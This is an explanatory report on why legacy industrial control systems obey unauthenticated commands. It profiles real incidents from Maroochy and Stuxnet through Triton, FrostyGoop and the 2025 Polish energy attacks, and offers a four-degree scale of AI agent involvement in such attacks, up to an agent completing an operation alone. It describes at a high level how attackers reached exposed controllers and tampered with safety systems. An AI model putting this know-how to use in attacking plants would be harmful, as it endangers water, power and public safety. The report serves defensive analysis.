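# Autonomous AI agents as a threat to legacy industrial control systems

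## What control systems are and why old ones obey any sender

Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers and networks that run physical processes, such as opening valves in refineries, switching breakers on power grids and pumping drinking water through towns. They are part of operational technology (OT), a wider class that also includes building heating, rail signalling and electronic door locks, and is distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Much OT is old, and much of it carries out any correctly formed command it receives, whoever sent it.

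The danger has been limited because most outsiders could not reach the equipment, and most of those who could did not know what to do next. Internet connections have made the equipment easier to reach. Whether AI agents will make up for outsiders' lack of knowledge is an open question. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools, with little or no human direction between steps.

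### One water tank

A water utility wants to keep the level in a town's hilltop tank between, say, three and five metres. A sensor measures the level and sends the figure to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer in a cabinet nearby. The PLC starts a pump when the level drops to three metres and stops it at five. Engineers call this cycle a control loop and the two levels set points. Such loops run continuously, and nobody has to be present. One cycle can take anything from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards institute.

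People interact with the PLC through two other machines. The operator screen shows the level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and lets an operator change a set point, for example from five to four and a half. The engineering workstation is a computer with the manufacturer's software on it. An engineer uses it to write and load the PLC's program, and so can change what the PLC does when the level reaches five.

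A utility with forty tanks and pumping stations cannot keep staff at each, so it runs supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software in a control centre. The software requests readings from every site at fixed intervals, every five seconds or every minute in NIST's example, and sends new set points when an operator orders them. A refinery, with everything on one site, would more likely use a distributed control system. Both systems rely on sensors, controllers, and the pumps, valves and motors that the controllers drive.

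The last component is the safety system, a separate controller that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits. For the water tank on the hill, it would have its own level sensor and would cut power to the pump if the water passed, say, five and a half metres. Its value is that it works independently, so a fault in the PLC should not affect it. Designers used to keep safety systems unconnected to the rest of the plant, but some newer products let them exchange data with the control system or put both in one box. According to NIST, full safety systems are found mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A small water tank may have only an overflow pipe, which has no network connection.

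Interference with each part has a different result. If somebody raises the upper set point far above the rim, the pump runs until the tank spills or the safety system trips. False readings on the operator screen don't change the water level, but they may mislead staff into doing the wrong thing. Disabling the safety system has no effect until something else goes wrong. Any of this can also happen by accident. One of NIST's examples is an operator who types 100 as a set point instead of 10. The PLC handles a mistake, an attack and a legitimate order in the same way, provided the message is in the right form.

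### Why the protocols check nobody

The sensor, the PLC and the screens exchange short messages in an agreed format called a protocol. Most of the relevant messages read or set a value. In an unauthenticated protocol, the receiving device acts on a valid message without checking who sent it.

Modbus is the best-known case. Modicon, a controller maker that is now part of Schneider Electric, introduced it in 1979, and it became the common protocol for factory equipment. The Modbus Organization's *What is Modbus?* reports that hundreds of vendors have built it into thousands of different devices, and that industry analysts have counted more than seven million Modbus devices in North America and Europe. It spread because it was simple, free to use and the same for everybody.

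The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, notes that Modbus was meant for dedicated lines or closed networks, never for open ones. Anyone who could send a PLC a message over a dedicated line was already on site and could just as easily have switched off the pump by hand. Checking the sender would therefore have added almost no protection, and it would have used memory and processing power that small controllers could not spare.

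The American company Harris developed DNP3 for the remote control of substations and other distant utility sites, and handed the specification to a users' association in November 1993, according to the DNP Users Group's *Overview of DNP3 Protocol*. Its designers wanted it to carry messages over radio and fibre and stay close to international standards for remote control. Siemens brought out its S7-200, S7-300 and S7-400 controllers in 1994, according to Real Time Automation's *Siemens S7 Controllers*, and these also exchanged commands with the engineering workstation over a protocol that did not check the sender. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for control systems, wrote in *Siemens SIMATIC Controllers Password Protection Vulnerability* (2011) that the designers of many industrial protocols had intentionally left out security features. A plant buys its pumps, drives and controllers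 from different makers, and a device from one maker may fail a check that another adds.

Control networks then moved to Ethernet, which office use had made cheap, and TCP/IP, the internet's transport standard, came with it. The makers of Modbus registered a version for TCP/IP in 1996, according to Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), and the open specification followed in 1999. The old messages stayed the same and travelled inside a new wrapper. Owners did not need new controllers, since a small gateway could translate between the old wiring and the new network.

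The Modbus Organization promotes Modbus TCP/IP by pointing out that a device in Europe "can be addressed over the Internet from anywhere in the world" and that a maintenance engineer can log on to the plant from home. This is useful, especially for a utility whose tanks are spread across many sites. But Modbus TCP/IP added no way to verify the sender. A PLC that had accepted commands only over a cable in its cabinet now accepted them from any machine with a network path to it, and had no way to check whether that machine was authorized to send them.

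Who can reach a PLC on TCP/IP depends on how its owner has set up the network. The PLC may sit behind several firewalls, or it may be an exposed device, which anyone can reach directly from the public internet. In both cases, the protocol does not check who sent a command.

In February 2026 guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named three protections that legacy industrial protocols lack, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Without authentication, a programmable logic controller (PLC) cannot tell an operator's command from a stranger's. Without integrity protection, someone on the network can alter a command in transit without either end noticing. Without confidentiality, anyone on the network can read it. Authenticated versions of the main protocols exist, including one for Modbus since 2018, but few plants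 use them.

### Three weaknesses with three different remedies

The word "vulnerable" covers three different conditions in this equipment, but people tend to use it for all of them and ask when the patch is coming. One episode from 2011 included examples of nearly all of these conditions.

In May of that year Dillon Beresford, a researcher at the firm NSS Labs, reported a set of problems in Siemens S7 controllers to ICS-CERT, which sorted them in its *Siemens SIMATIC PLCs Reported Issues Summary (Update A)*. One was an ordinary software flaw, an error in the S7-1200's small web server that let an attacker force the controller into a stopped state. Siemens issued a patch, and ICS-CERT confirmed that installing it fixed the problem.

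Insecure settings are a separate problem from software flaws. Equipment often arrives with a standard password or with its protective features switched off, and the installer leaves it that way. NIST points out that attackers can read product manuals as easily as customers can, and the manuals commonly give the password. A patch can't fix this because the software works as its programmers intended. The owner has to change the setting, which takes minutes but requires knowing that the device exists, and NIST also lists missing device inventories among the common weaknesses.

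The lack of authentication is a matter of design. The S7 controllers took commands over a protocol called ISO-TSAP, which ICS-CERT found was working to specification but did not authenticate anyone. ICS-CERT declined to call this a vulnerability in the protocol, since it was never designed to provide security, but accepted that the devices using it were open to attack. An attacker with access to the automation network could take complete control of the PLC. ICS-CERT told owners not to expect near-term patches for all the issues and warned that retrofitting a fix could break the communications on which the process depended.

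When ICS-CERT published the summary, Siemens had one patch. It dealt with two of the reported issues, the web server and a weak password check, both on the S7-1200.

Some cases are hard to classify. Certain S7-300 versions had a username and password built in for diagnostic work. These resemble a default password, but they count as a flaw because the manufacturer fixed them in the code, so the owner cannot change them and only new software from the manufacturer removes them. A design weakness can also undermine a good setting. ICS-CERT advised owners to put a strong password on every PLC, but warned in the same alert that controllers with passwords were still susceptible, because an attacker on the network could intercept the password and make unauthorised changes. The advice was still worth following, although a password could not supply the protection that the protocol lacked.

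Official warnings usually list known software vulnerabilities, default passwords and insecure legacy protocols together. A joint notice from CISA (2025) and partner agencies names all three in one sentence, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre has a similar list. Patching fixes only the software flaws, so these lists, though fine as checklists, can give a manager the impression that a fully patched plant is safe. Where the design is at fault, the owner can replace the equipment or add a compensating control, which is a protection outside a device that cannot itself be fixed. One example is a firewall that lets only the operator's machine communicate with the PLC.

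An AI model that is good at finding software flaws changes little for a PLC that still has its factory password or uses an unauthenticated protocol, because an attacker who can reach that PLC does not need to find a flaw. The attacker may lack knowledge of the equipment and the plant, though, and a model could help with that.

### Why the old equipment stays, and what its owners put first

A legacy system is one that predates modern security, or that its maker no longer updates, but that is still in use. Office computers last three to five years, while NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. The S7 line is more than thirty years old, and Real Time Automation says a lot of its legacy equipment is still in service. Owners have practical reasons to keep such systems. The PLC on the hill does its one job correctly and will keep doing so as long as the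 hardware lasts. The pump, the pipework and the program were built around it, and utilities extend such installations more often than they design new ones.

Changing the system also interrupts the process it controls. Restarting the PLC may stop the pump while the town still needs water, so the utility has to wait until the tank is full and demand is low. In larger plants, staff plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both the manufacturer and the owner test an update thoroughly before anyone installs it. Often only one vendor can support the system, and it may withdraw support if the owner adds a third party's security software without its approval. For some old products, the manufacturer never issues a patch.

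These habits reflect different priorities from those of an office. A bank worries first about who can read its data. In OT, NIST ranks safety first, then the integrity and availability of the process, then confidentiality. The level in a water tank is hardly a secret, but it has to be correct, and the pump has to run. Some standard IT precautions are therefore hazardous in OT. Locking a screen after several wrong passwords protects a bank account, but it could keep an operator from stopping a pump while the tank overflows. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

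These priorities only partly explain the missing sender checks. They account well for the lack of encryption, since secrecy comes last. But a forged command is a failure of integrity, which ranks near the top, and the operators CISA interviewed for its 2026 guidance said they wanted protection against it. The obstacles are the age of the equipment, the cost of replacing it, and the fear that a new check will one day block a legitimate command.

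### Four degrees of AI involvement

The phrase "AI attack" can mean that somebody asked a chatbot a question, or that software broke into a network on its own. The scale below separates these cases by what the model does and what people still have to do.

| Degree | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions | Explains a manual, an error message or a protocol | Everything that touches the target |
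| 2. Writes a script | Produces a program for a task that somebody describes | Run the program, judge the result, decide what comes next |
| 3. Acts under direction | Works as an agent: runs tools on the target's network and reads the results | Choose the target, steer from stage to stage, step in when something fails |
| 4. Completes the operation alone | Works as an agent that chooses and carries out every step | Set the goal |

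The first three degrees are AI-assisted attacks, in which people direct and a model does part of the work. Only the fourth is fully autonomous. The third and fourth are the hardest to tell apart, and the useful test is who decides what to do when something goes wrong. A person who reads the error and decides what to try next is directing the attack. If the person only presses "continue", their role is little more than formal, and the operation is close to the fourth degree, whatever the attacker calls it.

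One operation can also sit at several points on the scale. An agent might get through an office network almost unaided, while the people behind it use the same model only to ask what a PLC is for. The model's small role in the control system work matters more for the water tank, so it is worth rating that work separately from the steps that led up to it.

A high degree on the scale shows that much of the work no longer needs a skilled person, which is the point in dispute. The scale does not measure harm or the skill of the people involved, and an expert who asks a model two questions may do far more damage than a novice with an agent. There is often little evidence for placing a case on the scale. The utility can see the commands that reach its equipment but cannot tell from them whether a person or a model wrote them. The company that runs the model may have the whole conversation, but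 it cannot see what happened to the pump.

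## Attacks built on close knowledge of one kind of plant

Even when a PLC carries out any valid command, an intruder still has to work out which commands would do harm at that particular plant, and how its operators and safety system would respond. Seven cases between 2000 and 2022 give an idea of how much work this takes. People did all of it, because AI agents able to help did not yet exist, so the cases are a baseline for the work an agent would have to replace.

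### Maroochy, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane in Australia, had 880 kilometres of sewers and 142 pumping stations. The contractor Hunter Watertech had fitted each station with a small computer that received commands from a control centre by radio. Vitek Boden, an engineer, was the contractor's site supervisor for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement and asked the council for a job, but the council turned him down in January 2000.

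Soon afterwards, pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the control centre, and stations dropped out of contact. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* examines in detail the evidence from Boden's trial that explains these faults. Boden drove around the district at least 46 times with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of Hunter Watertech's station computers. From the car he sent commands under the address of a real pumping station, and the system did not check whether they came from there.

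The council had just bought the system and suspected the usual early faults of new equipment. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software, which did not help, and its engineers could see little because the system kept no log. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction for the US Department of Energy, the first logging program dates from early February, and the engineers concluded on 16 March that a person was causing the faults. Their investigator then gave one station a new number, so that any message under the old number had to be false, but the intruder switched to another number.

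Crews went out to work the pumps by hand but could not keep up, and on 26 March a station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran along more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. The spill was about 2 per cent of what the sewers carried on an average day. An Australian environmental official said that marine life died and the creek turned black. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring and clean-up, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. Police stopped Boden's car on the night of 23 April and found the equipment inside. The intrusions then stopped, but Idaho National Laboratory found that the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

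This case has the firmest attribution in the group because a jury heard the evidence. It convicted Boden on 30 counts, and the court sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss report that his appeal failed in March 2002. But according to the court record in Queensland Judgments, the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 and left the sentence unchanged, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

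Boden needed no test equipment because he had spent two years supervising the installation of the system he attacked. Witnesses told the court that the intruder knew the system in more detail than even the council's technical staff were likely to. Boden also benefited greatly from the council's initial assumption that its new system was faulty, because for weeks nobody looked for an intruder.

### Stuxnet, found in 2010

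Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of tall, fast-spinning centrifuges, whose rotors break easily. Stuxnet was software that interfered with the Siemens controllers running them. A small Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have developed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought*. Neither government has formally acknowledged this. Much of the public case rests on what unnamed officials told David Sanger of the *New York Times* about the operation, which he published in 2012.

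Estimates of the work behind Stuxnet have grown as more evidence has emerged. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimated that a core team of five to ten people had worked for six months, not counting managers, quality control and the people who would have had to build test systems resembling the target. Symantec later found an older version that was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. Development therefore began at least two years before the first known release, and about four years before the breakages that analysts usually link to Stuxnet. According to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), a sabotage tool that corrupted engineering calculations but did not touch controllers also dates from 2005.

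*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives the most detailed account of what the attackers behind Stuxnet had to know. Langner, a German control-system consultant, compared the code with photographs, inspection reports and press footage of Iran's enrichment plant. The older version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The later version changed the speed of the rotors. Both required knowledge of how Iran had arranged its centrifuges, valves and sensors, including improvised features that a standard plant would not have. Langner argues that such complicated software could not have worked without thorough testing on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones behave differently. He infers this from the physics, and nobody has publicly shown such a test plant.

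The attackers used previously unknown flaws in Windows to spread the later version between office-type computers, but they needed no such flaws at the controllers. Langner found that Stuxnet relied there on legitimate features of the Siemens S7 products, the line whose lack of sender checks Beresford reported a year later. Installing every controller patch would not have made an owner any safer.

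It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the site. They found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. But these machines often broke anyway, with failure rates that could reach ten per cent a year, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. The three analysts could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment Stuxnet was looking for, because the IAEA did not know. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers knew more about that equipment than the inspectors did.

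Langner estimates that the campaign set Iran back about two years, and thinks the attackers limited the damage on purpose. Breaking everything at once would have exposed them and gained little, since Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. The older version's careful monitoring of the machines' condition supports his view. Albright and colleagues leave open the possibility that protective systems outside Stuxnet's control saved some of the centrifuges. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because a deliberately limited attack and one that fell short would leave similar damage.

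The software's close fit to one plant was also a weakness. Langner notes that the older version would have stopped working if Iran had changed the number of centrifuges in a group, which Iran later did. The attackers also could not stop the software once it was inside a controller. It went on to infect roughly 100,000 computers around the world, largely through contractors who carried it between their clients' networks. Very few of those computers had anything to do with uranium, and the software did not interfere with processes at other plants.

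### Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power at three Ukrainian distribution companies within half an hour of each other, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, reports at least 27 affected substations. The real figure was probably higher, since one company alone reported 30.

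The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They got into the office networks through emails with infected attachments, collected staff passwords, and used the companies' remote connections to reach the control networks. Those connections appear to have required only a password, and nobody seems to have been monitoring the control networks for unusual activity.

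According to SANS and E-ISAC, attackers caused the outage by remotely taking over the operators' workstations and opening the circuit breakers through the ordinary control screens, one substation after another. Public discussion at first blamed malicious software found on the companies' computers, but SANS and E-ISAC say the software gave the attackers access and later slowed the repair. The attackers also wiped computers, ruined the devices that carried orders to the substations, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

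The three companies each ran different control software, and the attackers needed to know all of it as a dispatcher would. They also needed specially written software to ruin the devices at the substations. SANS and E-ISAC have "high confidence" that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. The two organizations were most impressed by the long, patient study of three networks and the timing of the attack across several sites.

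A US government team went to Ukraine and interviewed staff at six organisations, including three where the intruders had got in but had not affected operations. The team concluded in ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that outside attackers had caused the outages, but noted that it had not been able to examine the technical evidence independently. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services almost at once, and the US government formally did so in a 2021 addition to the alert. American prosecutors had already charged six officers of Russian military intelligence in October 2020 over a series of attacks that included this one. Security firms call the group Sandworm. None of the six has stood trial.

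An open breaker is easy to close again. The companies switched to manual operation and staff closed the breakers. Power returned in one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes. Two months later, the companies were still running with reduced control over their networks, but the attackers had damaged only communications equipment and computers. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national grid as low, though they accept that the three companies would have seen it very differently.

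### Ukraine, 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation north of Kyiv belonging to Ukrenergo, the national high-voltage grid operator, lost power. The outage cut about 200 megawatts from the city's supply, roughly a fifth of its demand at the time. Engineers restored the supply by hand in a little over an hour.

The 2016 attack was nominally smaller than the one in 2015, but its software was far more ambitious. The Slovak security firm ESET and the American firm Dragos published the first analyses in June 2017, naming the software Industroyer and Crashoverride respectively. In 2015 people had clicked through operator screens, whereas this program could send commands to grid equipment by itself, in four of the protocols that substations use. It also had a component for disabling protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous and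 so protect a substation much as a safety system protects a refinery.

Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, reexamined the case in 2019 using the code and Ukrenergo's network logs. He concluded that the blackout was only a first step. He thought the attackers expected engineers to rush to restore power by hand, as they had in 2015, and wanted the relays disabled when they did. A surge could then have damaged equipment that takes months to replace.

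Mistakes in the software prevented the planned damage. A programming error in how the tool addressed the relays kept its messages from reaching them, so the substation's protection still worked when engineers reconnected it. Other errors in its handling of grid protocols seem to have kept it from operating many of the breakers on its list. Slowik had to infer the plan from a tool that failed, so the plan is less certain than the addressing error, which is visible in the code. Even if the attack had succeeded, other protection in the grid might have limited the damage.

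American prosecutors attributed this attack to the same six officers. The attackers' preparation time is not publicly known. They had experience of Ukraine's grid from the previous year, and people on the team understood both substation protocols and protection engineering, a speciality even within the power industry. Either they had no realistic test set-up for the relays or they did not use one properly, since a trial against a single real device on a network should have exposed the fault.

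### Triton, 2017

In June 2017, part of a petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast shut down automatically. Press reports later identified the complex as Petro Rabigh. Staff attributed the shutdown to an ordinary fault and restarted. On 4 August it shut down again, and this time investigators found unfamiliar software on a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety system.

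In December 2017, the American firm FireEye published the first analysis of attack software it named Triton. Triton could read and rewrite the program inside one model of Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. It was the first publicly known attack software to target a safety system.

These controllers contain three processors that run the same program and constantly compare results. If the results differ in a way the controller cannot resolve, it treats this as a fault and shuts the process down, because a needless shutdown is less harmful than an explosion. FireEye found that a check between the processors had failed after the attackers tried to change the program. The controllers then shut the plant down safely, as designed. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were building the ability to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident.

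The attackers had some luck. Schneider Electric found that staff had left the controller's physical key switch in the position that allows program changes, when it should have been set to block them. Had the attackers' code been cleaner, the controllers would have kept running with a hidden alteration. To hurt anybody, the attackers would also have had to push the process beyond safe limits through the main control system, and know the chemistry of that unit well enough to do so. Investigators recovered no finished plan for this, so the worst case remains an inference, though it is hard to think of an innocent reason for rewriting a refinery's safety controller.

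According to press accounts, the intruders first entered the company's office network in 2014, about three years before the shutdowns. The protocol between the workstation and the safety controller was proprietary and had no public documentation, so someone had reverse-engineered it. FireEye thought this would have required hardware and software that are not widely available. The attackers must have had a controller or something close to one, but they still did not anticipate how the three processors would respond in a live plant.

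In 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government research institute in Moscow. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020, and in March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh. They allege that he and others caused both shutdowns and then, in 2018, tried and failed to get into a US company that ran similar refineries. No court has tested the allegations, but FireEye and two arms of the US government have named the same institute.

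### Industroyer2, 2022

Sandworm tried to attack Ukrainian substations again six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. On 12 April 2022, ESET and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, announced that they had stopped an attack on a Ukrainian energy company. The attackers had scheduled it for the evening of 8 April. ESET named the software Industroyer2 and concluded with high confidence that its makers had worked from the source code of the 2016 tool.

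The new version handled one protocol, where the old one had handled four. It carried a fixed list of the equipment to switch off, so the attackers had to build a fresh copy for each victim. They had clearly studied this particular company. CERT-UA dated their entry to no later than February 2022, and the program's time stamp was 23 March. These dates suggest that they spent at least six weeks inside the network and built the tool about two weeks before the planned attack. They also planted programs to wipe the company's computers, much as in 2015.

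It is unknown whether Industroyer2 would have worked. Ukrainian officials estimated that a successful attack would have cut power to two million people, but they were hardly neutral, and the figure assumes that everything would have gone to plan for a group whose 2016 attack had not. An early CERT-UA document that reached the press referred to nine substations being temporarily switched off, but officials then called the document preliminary and mistaken. Defenders limited the attack by finding the software in time, during a war and with six years of experience with this opponent.

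The group succeeded later that year with a simpler method. Mandiant, a US security company, reported that Sandworm caused a power cut in Ukraine in October 2022 by misusing control software already installed at a substation, without writing a special tool for the grid. Mandiant thought the attackers might have developed the control-system part of the operation in as little as two months. The same team had needed far longer in 2015, and practice on Ukraine's grid had shortened the work.

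### Pipedream, 2022

Pipedream differs from these attacks because its makers did not build it around one victim. On 13 April 2022, the day after the Industroyer2 announcement, the US Department of Energy, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned of a set of tools for attacking industrial equipment, which Dragos called Pipedream and Mandiant called Incontroller. The tools could find, query and send commands to PLCs from Schneider Electric and Omron, and to servers using OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices of many makes. Some of the Schneider controllers used a programming system that hundreds of other manufacturers also build into their products, so the tools might also have worked on models the warning did not list.

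Langner argued in 2013 that only a state could have built Stuxnet, because its target was a single secret plant. Ordinary power stations, substations and chemical works buy standard equipment from a handful of suppliers. An attacker willing to accept less precision and reliability, he said, could write one tool for that equipment and use it at many sites. Pipedream is close to what he described.

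The US agencies also warned that the toolkit would let less skilled people do what had previously taken experts, because its modules came with a console resembling the interface of the device under attack. Some of what Boden knew about his radio network, or of the work that went into Triton's undocumented protocol, could now come ready-made. A much simpler reusable tool, FrostyGoop, did later cause damage, at a heating network in Ukraine in January 2024.

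Pipedream can help an attacker command a PLC, but it does not supply knowledge of the process. The attacker must still reach the PLC, find out what it controls, which could be a cooling pump or a car-park barrier, and predict what a command will do. An AI model might supply some of this knowledge, but nothing in the tool set did.

Nobody has publicly shown that Pipedream's makers used it to disrupt a plant. Dragos and Mandiant both judged that a state was behind it. Mandiant thought the evidence was consistent with Russia but largely circumstantial, and the US agencies named no country. It is not known how long the tools took to build or how investigators obtained them. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said in February 2023 that the group had been close to using them against about a dozen US electricity and gas sites, but he gave no public evidence that would let outsiders check how close.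 Early discovery gave manufacturers and owners a chance to prepare, which they did not have with Stuxnet or Triton. It also means there is no record of how the tools would have performed in a working plant, which is where Triton and the first Industroyer went wrong.

### Preparation and effect compared

Longer preparation did not reliably lead to a larger effect. Boden, an aggrieved engineer working alone with a car full of stolen equipment, polluted a canal. The team behind Triton, which may have had three years and the support of a research institute, caused two safe shutdowns. Boden knew his system from daily work and had spent two years learning to prevent the faults he set out to cause. The makers of Triton and the 2016 grid software were trying to defeat protective equipment, which engineers design to cope with the unexpected, and they had at most a copy of it to practise on.

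| Incident | Preparation time | Knowledge needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | About two years' work on the system, then weeks of intrusions | Inside knowledge of one sewage network; stolen radio equipment | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled; faults until October |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | At least two years before the first known release | Detailed design of one enrichment plant; probably a working test plant | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, probably because of it |
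| Ukraine, 2015 | More than six months inside the networks | Three companies' control software; test equipment for communications devices | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Not established | Four grid protocols; protective relays | About a fifth of Kyiv's demand lost for just over an hour; no known lasting damage |
| Triton, 2017 | About three years from first entry, by press accounts | An undocumented safety-controller protocol; probably a controller to study | Two emergency shutdowns; no reported injuries |
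| Industroyer2, 2022 | At least six weeks inside the network, with code from 2016 | One company's substation equipment | None confirmed; defenders stopped it |
| Pipedream, 2022 | Unknown | Widely used PLCs and a common data standard; users must supply knowledge of the plant | None known |

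## Attacks on exposed and poorly protected controllers

Since 2023, several groups have attacked whatever equipment they could reach: controllers connected directly to the internet, devices that still had their factory passwords, and networks with no internal barriers. Few attackers spend years studying one plant, and these groups often knew little about the process the equipment controlled. Most of the effects were brief, but one attack cut off people's heating for far longer than either Ukrainian blackout cut off power.

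### Oldsmar, 2021

The best-known case of this type may not have been an attack. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, a Florida town of about 15,000 people, reported that his cursor had moved by itself and raised the set point for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Sodium hydroxide makes water less acidic but burns skin in high doses. The operator immediately restored the original setting. Three days later the county sheriff told reporters that an intruder had come in through the plant's remote-access software, and the case became the standard example of a remote attempt to poison a town.

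The plant's computers were easy to break into. According to a Massachusetts state notice to water suppliers, they shared one remote-access password and seemed to have no firewall. But in 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, told a conference that the FBI had found no sign of outside access and that the operator had probably made the change himself by mistake. The FBI itself said only that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident.

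A jump from 100 to 11,100 looks like a typing error, similar to the mistyped set point in NIST's example. Weak protection made the sheriff's account plausible, and for two years few people asked for further evidence. The intrusions described below are supported by better evidence, but in several the first public account also came from officials who were still investigating.

### Unitronics controllers, 2023

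In late November 2023, a screen at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed a message declaring Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target. Israel was then at war in Gaza. The station, which maintains water pressure in two nearby townships, used a PLC from the Israeli company Unitronics. Staff switched the station to manual operation, and the water kept flowing.

A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers claimed the attack. The US government regards the group as a front for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In February 2024 the Treasury sanctioned six officials of the Guard's cyber command.

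The group had targeted one manufacturer's controllers, whoever owned them. The victims had left these controllers exposed to the internet with the factory password or no password. FBI, CISA and others' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which looks back at the episode, reports that the intruders compromised at least 75 devices. Besides defacing screens, they replaced the owners' control programs with their own code, which investigators were still finding in 2026.

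When a PLC loses its program, it stops controlling its equipment, and the consequences depend on whether staff can run that equipment by hand. Aliquippa's staff could, but in County Mayo, Ireland, where a small rural water scheme used the same make of controller, about 180 homes had no water for two days. Unitronics later changed its software to make owners set a new password, but this protected only those who installed the update.

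### Lviv, 2024

In late January 2024, more than 600 apartment blocks in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost their heating for almost two days in below-freezing temperatures. That July, Dragos published an account based partly on information from Ukraine's security service. It described a program Dragos called FrostyGoop, which reads and changes values in controllers over Modbus. Dragos considered it the first attack software to produce a physical effect through Modbus TCP/IP.

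The intruders seem to have entered the heating company's network in April 2023 through a flaw in an internet-facing router. The router, the company's servers and the heating controllers shared one network, so the intruders could reach the controllers directly. They installed older software on the controllers, which cut off the company's readings, and sent commands that gave the controllers false measurements. Modbus gave the controllers no way to reject these commands, and the pipes delivered cold water.

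Dragos linked the program to the outage with moderate confidence because a settings file found with it pointed to a controller of the make used in Lviv. Dragos did not say who was responsible. Some of the intruders' connections ran to addresses in Moscow, but this is weak evidence because anyone can rent a server there.

The attackers stayed in the network for about nine months, but their tool was simple and handled only Modbus. Its effect still lasted far longer than that of the more elaborate software used in the 2016 grid attack, because Lviv's network was so poorly protected and because restoring a heating system takes longer than closing an open breaker.

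### Risevatnet, 2025

A dam at Lake Risevatnet in western Norway mainly serves a fish farm and does not feed the power grid. On 7 April 2025 somebody logged in to its control panel, which was accessible over the internet and protected by a weak password, and opened a valve fully. Nobody noticed for about four hours. The dam released 497 litres a second above its required minimum flow, about seven million litres in all, into a riverbed that can carry 20,000 litres a second. Staff then closed the valve, and there was no damage.

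In August 2025 the head of Norway's domestic security service, Beate Gangås, blamed pro-Russian hackers and said that such operations aim to spread fear. The police had a video of the control panel, bearing the mark of a pro-Russian group, from the messaging service Telegram. Russia's embassy in Oslo rejected the accusation, which no court has tested.

Iranian hackers had already broken into the systems of a small dam outside New York City in 2013, with minimal effect on its operation, according to CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The intruder at Risevatnet did operate equipment, but seems not to have known or cared how much water the river could take. An attacker more intent on harm would have picked another dam, where the same password would have allowed much more damage.

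### Polish energy sites, 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published its findings a month later. At the farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing firewalls that allowed remote login without multi-factor authentication. Some of the firewalls also had known vulnerabilities. Inside, the attackers found control equipment with the manufacturers' default accounts still active.

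They used this access to ruin the software on devices at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating power. Because the connection was lost, people had to go to the sites to make repairs, and it is not publicly clear how long that took. At the heat and power plant, where the intruders had been stealing data for months, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers, and the heat supply continued.

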